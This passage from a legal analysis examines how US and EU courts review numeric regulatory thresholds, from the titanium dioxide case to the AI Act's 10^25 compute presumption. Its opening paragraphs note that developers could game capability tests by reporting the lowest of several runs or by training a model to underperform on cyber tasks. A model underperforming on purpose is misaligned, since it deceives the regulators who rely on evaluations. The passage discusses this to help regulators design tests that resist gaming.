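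A capability threshold can impose duties before release, but it can't require a developer to protect a model's weights during training. A score is also less permanent than a compute total. A model that scores 46 in January might score 55 in June with better software around it, even without further training. The rule should specify whether the agency can retest a model. Otherwise, a developer will argue that it relied on the first result.

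Retesting also creates an opportunity for gaming. A model with a true skill of 54 has about an 18 percent chance of scoring below 50 on any one version of the test. If its developer could take five different versions and report only the lowest score, the chance of escaping would be:

1 − 0.82^5 ≈ 63 percent

The agency can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging them. It is harder to stop a developer from training a model to do badly on cyber tasks in a way that a customer could later reverse. *Legal Considerations* describes training compute as difficult to manipulate, which is true of the total, but a developer can use distillation to get around a compute threshold.

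An agency can use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test score to decide which developers bear the heavier duties. Small developers then avoid the expense of testing, and developers of harmless models avoid the heavier duties even if they used a lot of compute. But a dangerous model that used little compute wouldn't have to be tested, so the agency would also need the power to order a test when it had reason to worry.

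### If the test is secret

The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is part of a voluntary scheme, which makes it hard to challenge in court. If a binding statute used such a test and allowed ordinary judicial review, a court's decision would depend on which parts of the test the agency kept secret.

The government has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Published tasks soon end up in training data. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledges that secrecy also keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but she objects that outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Drug approvals and environmental permits, by contrast, involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can examine.

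A court would probably accept secret tasks if the agency published enough about the method for outsiders to criticize it. That would include the threshold and the reasons for it, the kinds of task and the number of each, the tools and time allowed, the error rate, and a few retired tasks as examples. Independent experts with security clearances could check the rest. The developer should also get its own score and a description of the tasks its model solved.

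A secret threshold would be much harder to defend, even if Congress exempted the agency from the disclosure duty in *Portland Cement*. If judges read the evidence in private, no opposing party could tell them that ten tasks had leaked or that the tasks were closely related, and few judges would notice either problem on their own. If the agency also withheld the number of tasks, the developer couldn't calculate the margin of error.

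The agency would be in the worst position if it had no written test results. Londoño writes that when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an evaluation by experts. An agency can keep its record secret from the public, but under ordinary review it still needs one to show the judges. The FAA lost the runway-light case even though it had a letter from one employee, and verbal evidence would be weaker than that.

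## How EU courts look for a manifest error

The European Union has no Administrative Procedure Act, and its judges built their rules for reviewing technical decisions from the EU treaties and their own earlier cases. The General Court in Luxembourg, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, hears most cases that companies bring. The Court of Justice hears appeals from it on points of law only.

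### Getting a number before EU judges

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a challenger has two months to ask for the annulment of an EU act. The courts' rules add 14 days when the time runs from publication in the EU's Official Journal, and another ten for distance, wherever the challenger is based. A company that wanted to challenge a regulation published on February 18, 2020 had until May 13.

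Member states and the main EU institutions can challenge an EU act without showing that it affects them. A company can challenge any decision addressed to it. It can also challenge a general measure that isn't legislation, such as a delegated act, if the measure directly concerns it and applies without further implementing steps. Legislation passed by the European Parliament and the Council (the body of national ministers) is much harder for a company to challenge. The company must show "individual concern", meaning that the act affects it because of something that sets it apart from everyone else, almost as if the act had named it. A company can't normally show this just by exceeding a threshold that any growing company might exceed.

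Campaign groups rarely meet that test. In environmental matters, they can instead ask the Commission to review its own act and then challenge the reply in court. A safety group that thought an AI threshold was too high probably couldn't use that route.

A company that has missed the deadline for challenging a general act directly may still be able to contest it under Article 277 TFEU. When an institution applies the act to the company, the company challenges that decision in time and argues that the general act is unlawful. In a recent example from a case-law digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Council had frozen the funds of Positive Group, a Russian technology company, under a rule covering IT firms licensed by Russia's security service. Positive Group challenged both the freeze and the rule, and lost on both in September 2025. Amazon has used the same plea against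 an EU user-number threshold. If the plea succeeds, the judges disregard the general act in that case, but it stays in force for everyone else.

The remaining route starts in a national court, where a company facing a national authority that applies an EU act can argue that the act is invalid. The national judge cannot declare the act invalid and must refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Since *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), a company that could without doubt have sued directly, but missed the two-month deadline, cannot raise the same objection in a national court.

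### A microscope in Munich

The leading case on technical discretion is *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), which the Court of Justice decided on a reference from a German court. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first admitted the microscope duty-free, but in 1982 it demanded 31,110 marks in duty. When the university objected, the office referred the matter to the Commission, which decided in 1983 that a Philips model was equivalent.

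Until then, the Court of Justice had overturned such decisions only for a manifest error or a misuse of power. Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that this review gave enough protection and asked the Court whether the decision was valid. The Court kept the Commission's discretion but held that discretion makes procedural guarantees more important. An institution must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons. Otherwise a court cannot tell whether the facts justified using the discretion.

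The Commission had failed on every point. It always followed the advice of a group of experts because it had no other source of information. Yet nothing showed that the experts knew chemistry, biology or geology, or had consulted anyone who did. The university, which knew best what it needed the microscope for, had no chance to address the experts. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision about another instrument. The Court declared the decision invalid without deciding whether the Philips microscope was as good as the one the university had chosen.

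The 1991 ruling on expertise goes further than most American cases. The EU judges required institutions to consult relevant experts, as Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program now wants US agencies to do. The right to be heard is narrower and protects someone whose individual case an institution is deciding. A company generally cannot invoke it against a rule that applies to everyone unless the governing law provides for consultation.

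### What makes an assessment implausible

In *Austria v Commission* (2025), the General Court applied the test to a numeric threshold. The EU lists economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable investments. In 2022 the Commission added some gas-fired power plants to the list by delegated act, subject to conditions. An expert group had advised a limit of 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. For plants without carbon capture, the Commission allowed 270 grams of direct emissions, or a yearly budget averaged over 20 years. Austria asked the court to annul the act.

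According to the digest from the Court of Justice of the European Union, judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant to a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions. They may not substitute their own assessment for the Commission's. The challenger must bring enough evidence to make the Commission's assessment implausible. A better study that contradicts that assessment may not be enough if a reasonable expert could still agree with the Commission. The courts fully review questions of law, as US courts now do.

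Austria lost its challenge. Gas plants without carbon capture could not meet the 100-gram limit, so a strict threshold would have left them outside the scheme and free of its other conditions, which were demanding. A new plant had to replace one burning coal or oil and cut emissions by at least 55 percent over its lifetime, and the country had to have committed to giving up coal. The judges treated the threshold as one part of a package, much as the US Supreme Court treated the zero in *Baltimore Gas*. They explained why 100 grams was too strict for these plants but not why the figure should be 270 rather than 200. The D.C. Circuit would probably have wanted an explanation for that choice.

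Austria also objected that the same act covered nuclear power. Article 290 TFEU reserves the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature, and Austria argued that a choice this political had to be one of them. This argument resembles the American major questions doctrine. The judges rejected it, reasoning that a choice can be controversial without being essential. Parliament and the Council had fixed the objectives and criteria, so the Commission could work out the technical conditions and adapt them to new technology.

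The duty to give reasons is also lighter than its American equivalent. On the same day, the General Court ruled on a challenge by Fédération environnement durable and others to the criteria for wind power. It held that reasons can be implicit, as long as the people affected can understand the decision and the court can review it. The Commission did not have to answer every point in the groups' request for review.

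### Acting before the proof is in

Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions may act on a risk that science has not confirmed. The main authority on the principle's limits is the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had been adding small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed because it made animals grow faster. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, which doctors needed closely related drugs to treat. Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition then advised that its use posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council withdrew the authorization that December anyway, and Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued.

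The judges upheld the ban. The Council needed a scientific risk assessment, carried out by independent experts and as thorough as the circumstances allowed, but not conclusive proof that resistance would spread or have serious consequences. The judges ruled out measures based on a hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (quoted in *Precautionary Principle*). An institution therefore cannot demand zero risk, since no company could prove its product entirely safe.

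The judges held that scientists estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, while politically accountable institutions decide how much risk is acceptable. The Council could reject its committee's conclusion, provided it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. It had met that standard by relying on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from national and international bodies. In the companion case on Alpharma's additive bacitracin zinc, the Court of First Instance (2002) upheld the ban even though the institutions had not asked the committee for an opinion on that substance. The court accepted this only as an exception, because other expert reports provided the scientific evidence.

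In practice, the division of labor between experts and officials is less clear. *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* points out that some experts are more precautionary than others, so choosing between two scientific opinions can also mean choosing how much protection people get. Wagner described the same problem in American agencies. Under *Pfizer*, an official at least has to decide openly what risk is acceptable and take responsibility for that decision.

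Precaution can also help a challenger who wants more protection, though less often. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden sued. One problem was that a worker's exposure in a field study exceeded the level the Commission itself treated as safe. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that the EU courts have followed a "quantitative threshold approach" in such cases, and finds this legally sound but too narrow to capture what precaution means. It is much harder for a challenger to win without showing that a numerical limit was exceeded. When Austria argued that the Commission should have ruled out every reasonable doubt about nuclear accidents and waste, the General Court answered that this would amount to requiring zero risk.

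### A fuel additive at 6 milligrams

In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court of Justice applied these ideas to a numerical limit in legislation. The additive MMT contains manganese and raises the octane rating of gasoline. A 2009 directive capped it at 6 milligrams of manganese per liter from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, and required a warning label. The Commission's original draft had no cap, and its impact assessment did not support one. Parliament and the Council added the cap during negotiations. Afton, which sold MMT, went to the High Court in London before Britain had written the directive into national law. The High Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the cap was valid.

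Afton argued that the legislature had made a manifest error because nobody had shown that MMT was harmful at the levels drivers used. The judges held that the impact assessment did not bind Parliament or the Council. Both institutions had considered scientific studies, including recent ones, that raised concerns about health and about damage to emission controls in cars. Scientists still disagreed about how harmful manganese from exhausts was to people, and the precautionary principle allowed lawmakers to act before that disagreement was resolved.

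Afton also relied on proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A measure must be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Where an institution has broad discretion, judges annul a measure on this ground only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Afton argued that a cap this low was in effect a ban, but the judges did not agree that it went too far. The cap was provisional, which helped the legislature's case. The directive required the Commission to develop a way of testing metallic additives and allowed lawmakers to revise the cap based on the results.

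The judgment is weakest on the choice of limit. The studies gave grounds for concern about MMT, but the Court did not require a calculation to support the limit of 6 milligrams or the later cut to 2. Challengers usually have a better chance if they attack the evidence that a risk exists than if they dispute where in a range the limit should fall.

### The titanium dioxide dispute

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, cosmetics, medicines and toys. In 2016 France's health and safety agency proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's expert panel, the Committee for Risk Assessment, chose the milder category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission followed the panel in a delegated regulation published in February 2020. The classification covered powders made up of at least 1 percent particles 10 micrometers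 across or smaller.

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment titanium dioxide brought direct actions under Article 263. The case depended on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumors after breathing high concentrations of very fine titanium dioxide dust.

Rat lungs have cells that swallow dust and carry it away. If the cells take in too much, they stop working, dust accumulates and the lungs become inflamed. Tumors that follow may be a response to the sheer amount of dust, so toxicologists distrust experiments with excessive "lung overload". The panel checked for this with the Morrow calculation, which estimates how much of the cells' volume the dust has filled. Researchers can weigh the dust, but they need its density to get from weight to volume:

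volume of dust = mass of dust ÷ density

The panel used the density of individual titanium dioxide particles, about 4 milligrams per cubic millimeter. But very small particles clump together, and the clumps have gaps in them. Suppose that a lung holds 40 milligrams of dust and that the clumps are half as dense as the solid (both figures are invented):

With individual particles: 40 ÷ 4 = 10 cubic millimeters

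With clumps: 40 ÷ 2 = 20 cubic millimeters

At half the density, the same mass of dust fills twice the space, so a study that passes the overload check at the higher density might fail it at the lower one.

In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the General Court annulled the classification. It found that the panel had made a manifest error by using the particle density without accounting for clumping, which left the Heinrich study too unreliable to support the result. The court added that the law covers only substances with an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, whereas here the harm came from the quantity of dust in the lungs. France and the Commission appealed, and the classification stayed valid in the meantime, according to Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR.

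Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who gives the Court of Justice independent opinions before it rules, sided with the Commission in February 2025. "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists," she wrote. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), a critical account from a law firm that advises industry, reviews her opinion. Ćapeta thought the panel had known about the clumping and had still preferred the standard density. She conceded that it had not clearly explained why, but said this did not prove that it had ignored the point. A court could still step in if the panel's choice was "scientifically impossible". Kila objects that almost no company could ever prove that, and she is right, because the test would let judges correct only absurd choices.

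On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had gone too far, but it still upheld the annulment. The press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that deciding whether the density the panel used was appropriate required a scientific assessment, which was not the General Court's job. But nothing in the panel's opinion showed that it had considered clumping when it chose the standard density, so it had left out a relevant factor. Scientific uncertainty about the right value did not excuse the omission.

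France and the Commission had also argued that a flaw in one study did not invalidate the classification, because the panel had weighed many studies together. The judges answered that a panel weighing evidence may give one study decisive weight, and that this panel had done so. An agency cannot defend its threshold by listing other supporting studies if the result depends on the flawed one. The judges did not rule on "intrinsic property", and nobody decided whether 1 percent was the right cutoff.

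### Did the Court of Justice draw a real line?

The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux welcomes the outcome but rejects the reasoning. The Court of Justice says that judges may fault an expert panel for failing to consider a factor but not for assessing it wrongly. He argues that courts often cannot separate the two, because deciding that clumping is a relevant factor already requires a scientific judgment that it affects the volume of dust. He adds that the Court of Justice misread the General Court's ruling. The General Court had only refused to presume that the standard density applied, without choosing a density itself, and the Court of Justice did nearly the same.

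Bailleux would rather have judges admit that they review the substance of scientific assessments. They would find a manifest error when an assessment defies logic or departs from mainstream scientific opinion, but would not try to settle genuine scientific controversies. He considers the titanium case easy because everyone accepted that clumps take up more room and that overload affects how reliable such a study is. A panel that ignored the clumps' extra volume therefore could not be sure about the overload.

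*Titanium dioxide* (2025), by the law firm Altius, defends the distinction as one between negative and positive review. A court may identify a mistake but may not determine the correct technical answer. The article acknowledges that the line is subtle, since finding a mistake often means engaging with the same considerations that decide the right result. *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, by the campaign group foodwatch, calls the judgment contradictory and expresses concern that it will encourage industry to challenge more classifications.

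Bailleux's account of the judges' reasoning is better, but the distinction still affects what the panel can do next. The panel cannot reuse a density that a court has ruled wrong, but if the court rules only that the panel failed to consider clumping, the panel can study the clumps, explain why the standard density is still suitable, and reach the same classification. Sarah Wilson and Rachael Wakefield-Rann of the University of Technology Sydney write that the courts found the density value "incorrect", but the Court of Justice deliberately did not rule that it was.

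### What hard-look review allows and this test does not

The titanium ruling would be familiar to an American judge because it rests on a ground recognized in *State Farm*, that an agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. The *Chenery* rule would likewise have kept the government's lawyers from supplying the missing explanation in court. The two systems differ more in judges' other powers.

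| Ground for setting a number aside | US hard-look review | EU manifest-error review |
|---|---|---|
| The agency ignored a relevant factor | Yes | Yes |
| The agency left a serious comment unanswered | Yes | Not by itself, if the reasons are clear enough to review |
| The legislature set the number on weak evidence | No | Yes, but only for a manifest error |
| A less burdensome measure would work as well | Only if the statute makes burden relevant or the agency ignored an obvious alternative | Yes, if the measure is manifestly inappropriate |
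| The judge thinks another number is better | No | No |

EU courts also review the scientific basis of legislation, which would surprise most American lawyers. Congress can choose a number without evidence, but in *Afton* the EU judges asked what studies Parliament and the Council had considered. They were lenient about the answer, but a legislature with no scientific basis at all would have risked having its measure declared invalid.

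EU institutions have more freedom than US agencies to err on the side of safety. In the lobster case, the D.C. Circuit rejected an agency's worst-case assumption because nothing in the statute called for it. An EU institution can rely on precaution as a general principle, so long as it has done the risk assessment that *Pfizer* requires. OSHA's assumption that no level of benzene was safe might still have failed in the EU courts, because it came close to demanding zero risk.

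EU judges also seem more willing to accept that something is too hard to measure. The challengers in the wind-power case argued that the Commission had ignored the backup electricity needed when the wind drops. The Commission won after replying that nobody could reliably quantify this, partly because the effect depends on which backup technology a country uses. The FCC gave a similar reason for leaving satellite competition out of its cable cap, but lost. However, the laws differed in that the EU's required the Commission to set criteria that were easy to apply and to assess each activity separately.

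Eleven days after the titanium judgment, a US federal court struck down California's cancer warnings for titanium dioxide in cosmetics. It found the science too disputed to meet the First Amendment test for compelled commercial speech, which requires a warning to be "purely factual and uncontroversial". In Luxembourg, by contrast, the Commission lost because of a gap in its panel's reasoning. It can classify the powder again if a new opinion fills that gap, even if the science is still unsettled.

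## EU user-number thresholds and the AI Act's 10^25 presumption

The closest EU precedents for a lawsuit over the AI Act's compute threshold concern online platforms. The Digital Services Act of 2022 puts extra duties on platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates a platform as "very large", its operator must assess the risks the service poses to society, pay for an independent audit and publish a database of its advertisements. The Act has a parallel category for search engines, and the Commission put ChatGPT in it in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

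### Amazon and the 45 million users

Amazon reported in February 2023 that its European store had more than 45 million monthly users, and the Commission designated the store in April. Amazon challenged the threshold itself under Article 277 TFEU, without disputing the count. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that Amazon could do this, because the designation would be invalid if the threshold was unlawful, but it upheld the threshold.

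The judges agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. But as in *Afton*, the measure would be unlawful only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon argued that marketplaces can't cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they don't form a system in which one failure spreads to the rest. The judges replied that the Act uses "systemic" for risks to society as a whole. Lawmakers had reasoned that a platform poses such risks once it reaches a tenth of the EU's roughly 450 million people:

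450 million × 10 percent = 45 million

The judges found no manifest error in that. They gave no reason for preferring 10 percent to 5 or 15.

Amazon also argued that lawmakers could have used a less burdensome approach, either qualitative criteria, such as a platform's effect on society, or a presumption that a company could rebut. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria in its impact assessment and rejected them because deciding case by case would be slower, costlier and less certain. Amazon answered that so few platforms are this large that the extra work would be small next to the companies' costs. The judges rejected this argument because Amazon did not deny that the process would be slower and costlier, and they reasoned that delay would postpone the duties and the cost would use up money the Commission needed for enforcement. They also applied a generous standard to a crude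 proxy, holding that the existence of a less burdensome measure does not by itself make the chosen one unlawful.

Amazon's last objection to the cutoff was unequal treatment. It argued that small marketplaces escape the extra duties even though illegal goods are more common on them, and that a platform popular in only one country would escape too, even if most people there used it. The judges asked only whether the distinction was arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. They reasoned that a large marketplace can expose more people to a dangerous product, and that a platform confined to one country is less likely to create a risk for the whole EU. Amazon's past success in keeping illegal goods out did not matter, because the store could still expose many people to them in the future.

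Amazon and the Commission have each appealed to the Court of Justice. In October 2026 the General Court also rejected a challenge by Technius, which runs the pornography site Stripchat. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty and equal treatment among the grounds. The court ruled even though the Commission had already dropped the site's designation.

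### Users that a company cannot separate

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had a better factual argument. It sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its site, and only the second activity counts as running an online platform. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated from its sales figures that only about 30 million of them had been exposed to other sellers' information, which would have put it below the threshold.

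The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025, and Zalando has appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), explains that the company could not tell which visitors had seen information from other sellers. Some products had a single page for all sellers, and a shopper learned who was selling only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore count all 83 million visitors.

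An AI developer could face the same problem with training compute. Suppose it uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations on a family of related models and believes that only 8 × 10^24 went into the one it releases. If it kept no records of how much compute each model used, the Commission could cite *Zalando* and count all 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

### The method belongs in a delegated act

The Commission charges each very large platform a yearly fee in proportion to its number of users. For 2023 it did not trust the companies' own figures, because the companies had counted users in different ways and some had kept their methods confidential. It took data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, applied one method to every platform, and attached a description of that method to each company's bill.

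Meta and TikTok sued, and on September 10, 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court approved of using a common method, since the fee depends on how platforms compare with each other. But the Digital Services Act required the Commission to set out its "detailed methodology" in a delegated act, and counting users was "an essential and indispensable element" of that methodology. To adopt a delegated act, the Commission must consult national experts and give Parliament and the Council a chance to object. It had avoided both steps by putting the method in an annex.

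The Commission said that a delegated act would be impractical because it might have to revise a detailed method every year. The judges pointed out that the Digital Services Act provides for delegated acts because markets and technology are expected to affect the user count. They left the fees in place while the Commission corrected its procedure. The Commission appealed, as reported by Brandstätter (2025) in *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*.

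Article 290 TFEU uses "essential" in a stricter sense. If the method for counting users had been essential in that sense, only the legislature could have set it.

A dispute over car exhaust turned on the stricter meaning. EU law limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometer. Many cars met the limit in the laboratory and far exceeded it on the road, so the EU introduced a road test. In 2016 the Commission, using a power to adjust technical details, let cars exceed the limit in that test by a factor of 2.1 for the first few years:

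80 × 2.1 = 168 milligrams per kilometer

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018 the General Court held that the limit was an essential element of the law, which the Commission could not loosen by calling the factor a technical adjustment. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment in January 2022 without ruling on that point. It held that the cities had no right to sue because the rule did not stop them from restricting traffic on their own streets and so did not directly concern them. A safety group that objected to a looser AI threshold would have an even weaker claim to be directly concerned.

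### How the AI Act's presumption works

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the legal standard rises as the best models improve. The US statute in the earlier hypothetical instead named particular dangers. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

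Article 52 sets out what happens next:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If those arguments don't persuade the Commission, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.
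4. The Commission may also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
5. The developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, if it has new, objective and detailed reasons.

The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its compute, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results and autonomy, and its number of registered users. The annex presumes that a model has wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission would have to treat similar models alike, just as EPA must treat similar counties alike when it applies its nine factors for identifying polluting counties.

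Article 52 gives developers a right to request reassessment if the Commission designated their models, but does not mention developers whose models crossed the 10^25 threshold and whose arguments against classification the Commission rejected. A model in the second group that was close to the best in 2026 may be far behind in 2028, and its developer would have to persuade the Commission to reopen the question without an express right to ask.

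The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its developer then has the basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy, but not the duties for systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

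The guidelines also let a developer choose how to estimate compute, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. But that margin creates a problem near the threshold. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations might really have used:

9 × 10^24 × 1.3 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25

A company that disputed a counting rule in the guidelines could cite the fee judgments and argue that the rule belonged in a delegated act, which Article 53 lets the Commission use to set calculation methods. The argument is weaker than TikTok's because the Digital Services Act required a delegated act, while the AI Act only permits one.

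These questions became more urgent on August 2, 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. These powers include fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Should the number go up or down?

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts amending the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December.

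The Commission has been under pressure to update the threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

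The right direction depends on what the threshold is for. If it should stay the same distance behind the largest training runs, which Epoch AI's middle scenario has growing 4.6-fold a year, then after two years it would be:

10^25 × 4.6 × 4.6 ≈ 2 × 10^26

If it should instead track a fixed level of capability, and the compute needed for that level falls sixfold a year, it would be:

10^25 ÷ 36 ≈ 3 × 10^23

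The Act's definition supports raising the threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But the Act also requires the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements", which allow developers to build frontier models with less compute. Anthropic trained some frontier models in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would therefore exclude some of the most advanced models, and the Commission would have to designate them one at a time. A smaller increase, perhaps to 3 × 10^25, would be easier to justify if the Commission first collected compute figures from developers.

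### Four possible lawsuits

The table ranks four lawsuits over the threshold by their prospects. The percentages are rough judgments of how likely a claimant would be to win, assuming the claimant is entitled to sue and has a reasonable case.

| Target of the lawsuit | Most likely claimant | Main obstacle | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused rebuttal | The model's developer | A high standard of proof | 30% |
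| A delegated act that moves the number | A newly covered developer, or a member state | The express power to amend | 15% |
| A failure to move the number | A member state | The words "when necessary" | 10% |
| The 10^25 threshold itself | A developer, under Article 277 | The "manifestly inappropriate" test | 3% |

The Digital Markets Act, a companion to the Digital Services Act, similarly presumes that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Meta tried to rebut this presumption for its Messenger and Marketplace services. On June 3, 2026, the General Court ruled against Meta on Messenger and in its favor on Marketplace in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission*.

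Meta argued that businesses and consumers had 67 million conversations a day by email and at most 5 million on Messenger. It also said that 73 percent of users had more than one messaging service. The judges found this evidence insufficient because the 73 percent figure came from Germany in a single year and Meta had no data on how much time people spent on each service. Meta had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was in doubt. The judges also refused to consider evidence that Meta had not first given to the Commission.

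The Commission had no direct count of businesses on Marketplace because they could sell through personal profiles. It instead counted "power sellers", Meta's internal category for people who post many listings, and found more than 100,000 a year. On July 31, 2023, Meta limited each user to 20 listings per category each month, too few to qualify as a power seller. By the Commission's measure, Marketplace no longer had any business users. But the Commission's decision that September described the limits as still to come and did not clearly explain why businesses remained. The judges annulled this part of the decision for inadequate reasons, without finding that the businesses had gone.

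An AI developer should therefore give the Commission all its evidence with the notification. The most useful evidence would be test scores showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, or cannot do most of what they do. A video generator that crossed 10^25 would be a good candidate for such a rebuttal. The Commission may reply that being behind the frontier is not alone a "specific characteristic" and that Article 52 allows only exceptional cases. That reply becomes less convincing as more models cross an old threshold, because most of them will be behind the frontier. If the Commission rejects dozens of rebuttals with standard wording, some of its decisions will probably fail as the one on Marketplace did. The developer would usually win only a new decision, which could go against it again.

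The standard of proof for rebutting the AI Act's presumption is unsettled. In *Meta*, the General Court based its standard partly on the word "manifestly". Article 52 of the AI Act does not use that word, but it requires a developer to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk, which may be just as demanding. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has challenged the General Court's standard in the Court of Justice. At a hearing in May, it argued that it only had to call the gatekeeper presumption into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

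If the Commission adopted a delegated act lowering the threshold to 10^24, newly covered developers could probably sue directly, since their duty to notify would follow without any further decision. They could not easily argue, as the cities did over the emission factor, that the Commission had changed an essential element, because Article 51(3) expressly lets it amend the number. Their better argument would be that a model trained with 10^24 operations is not among the most advanced. To rebut this, the Commission would need tests showing that some of these models are.

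If the Commission raised the threshold, a challenger would have a more interesting argument, but fewer parties could bring the case. The Commission may amend the number only to reflect the state of the art. If its documents showed that it had chosen 10^26 to spare European companies the expense, it would have used the power for a purpose the law does not mention. Parliament, the Council or a member state could sue on that ground, though Parliament or the Council could more easily block the act.

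If the Commission fails to update the 10^25 threshold, a claimant can call on it to act under Article 265 TFEU and sue if it takes no position within two months. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a deadline to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The General Court rejected the Commission's excuse that it was still working on an impact assessment. But the law in that case set a deadline, while Article 51(3) of the AI Act leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. The Commission could also answer that no change is needed yet. The claimant would then have to show that this answer was a manifest error, which will be hard to prove while experts and governments disagree about how to revise the number.

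Lawmakers could have written a stronger duty to update the AI Act's threshold, as they did in the Digital Services Act. Under that act, the Commission must adjust the 45-million-user threshold whenever the EU's population changes by at least 5 percent, to keep it at a tenth of the population. An equivalent clause in the AI Act might require a new threshold whenever the largest known training run has grown tenfold.

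The deadline for suing directly over the AI Act passed in October 2024. A developer can still challenge the 10^25 threshold under Article 277, as Amazon did with the user-number threshold, but only after the Commission has applied the threshold to it in a decision, such as one rejecting its rebuttal or imposing a fine. The developer would then have to show that the number was manifestly inappropriate. Evidence that 10^25 has become outdated would be of limited help, because EU courts judge an act on the facts at the time of its adoption, and few models were thought to exceed the threshold when lawmakers chose it. The developer would also have a weaker complaint than Amazon, which lost even though the user-number threshold allowed no rebuttal.

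## What a court orders when a threshold fails

When a court in the United States finds a threshold unlawful, it can order vacatur, which voids the rule, or it can send the rule back to the agency and leave it in force in the meantime. The second option, called remand without vacatur, can leave a company that won its case bound by the same threshold for years.

### Vacate the rule or send it back

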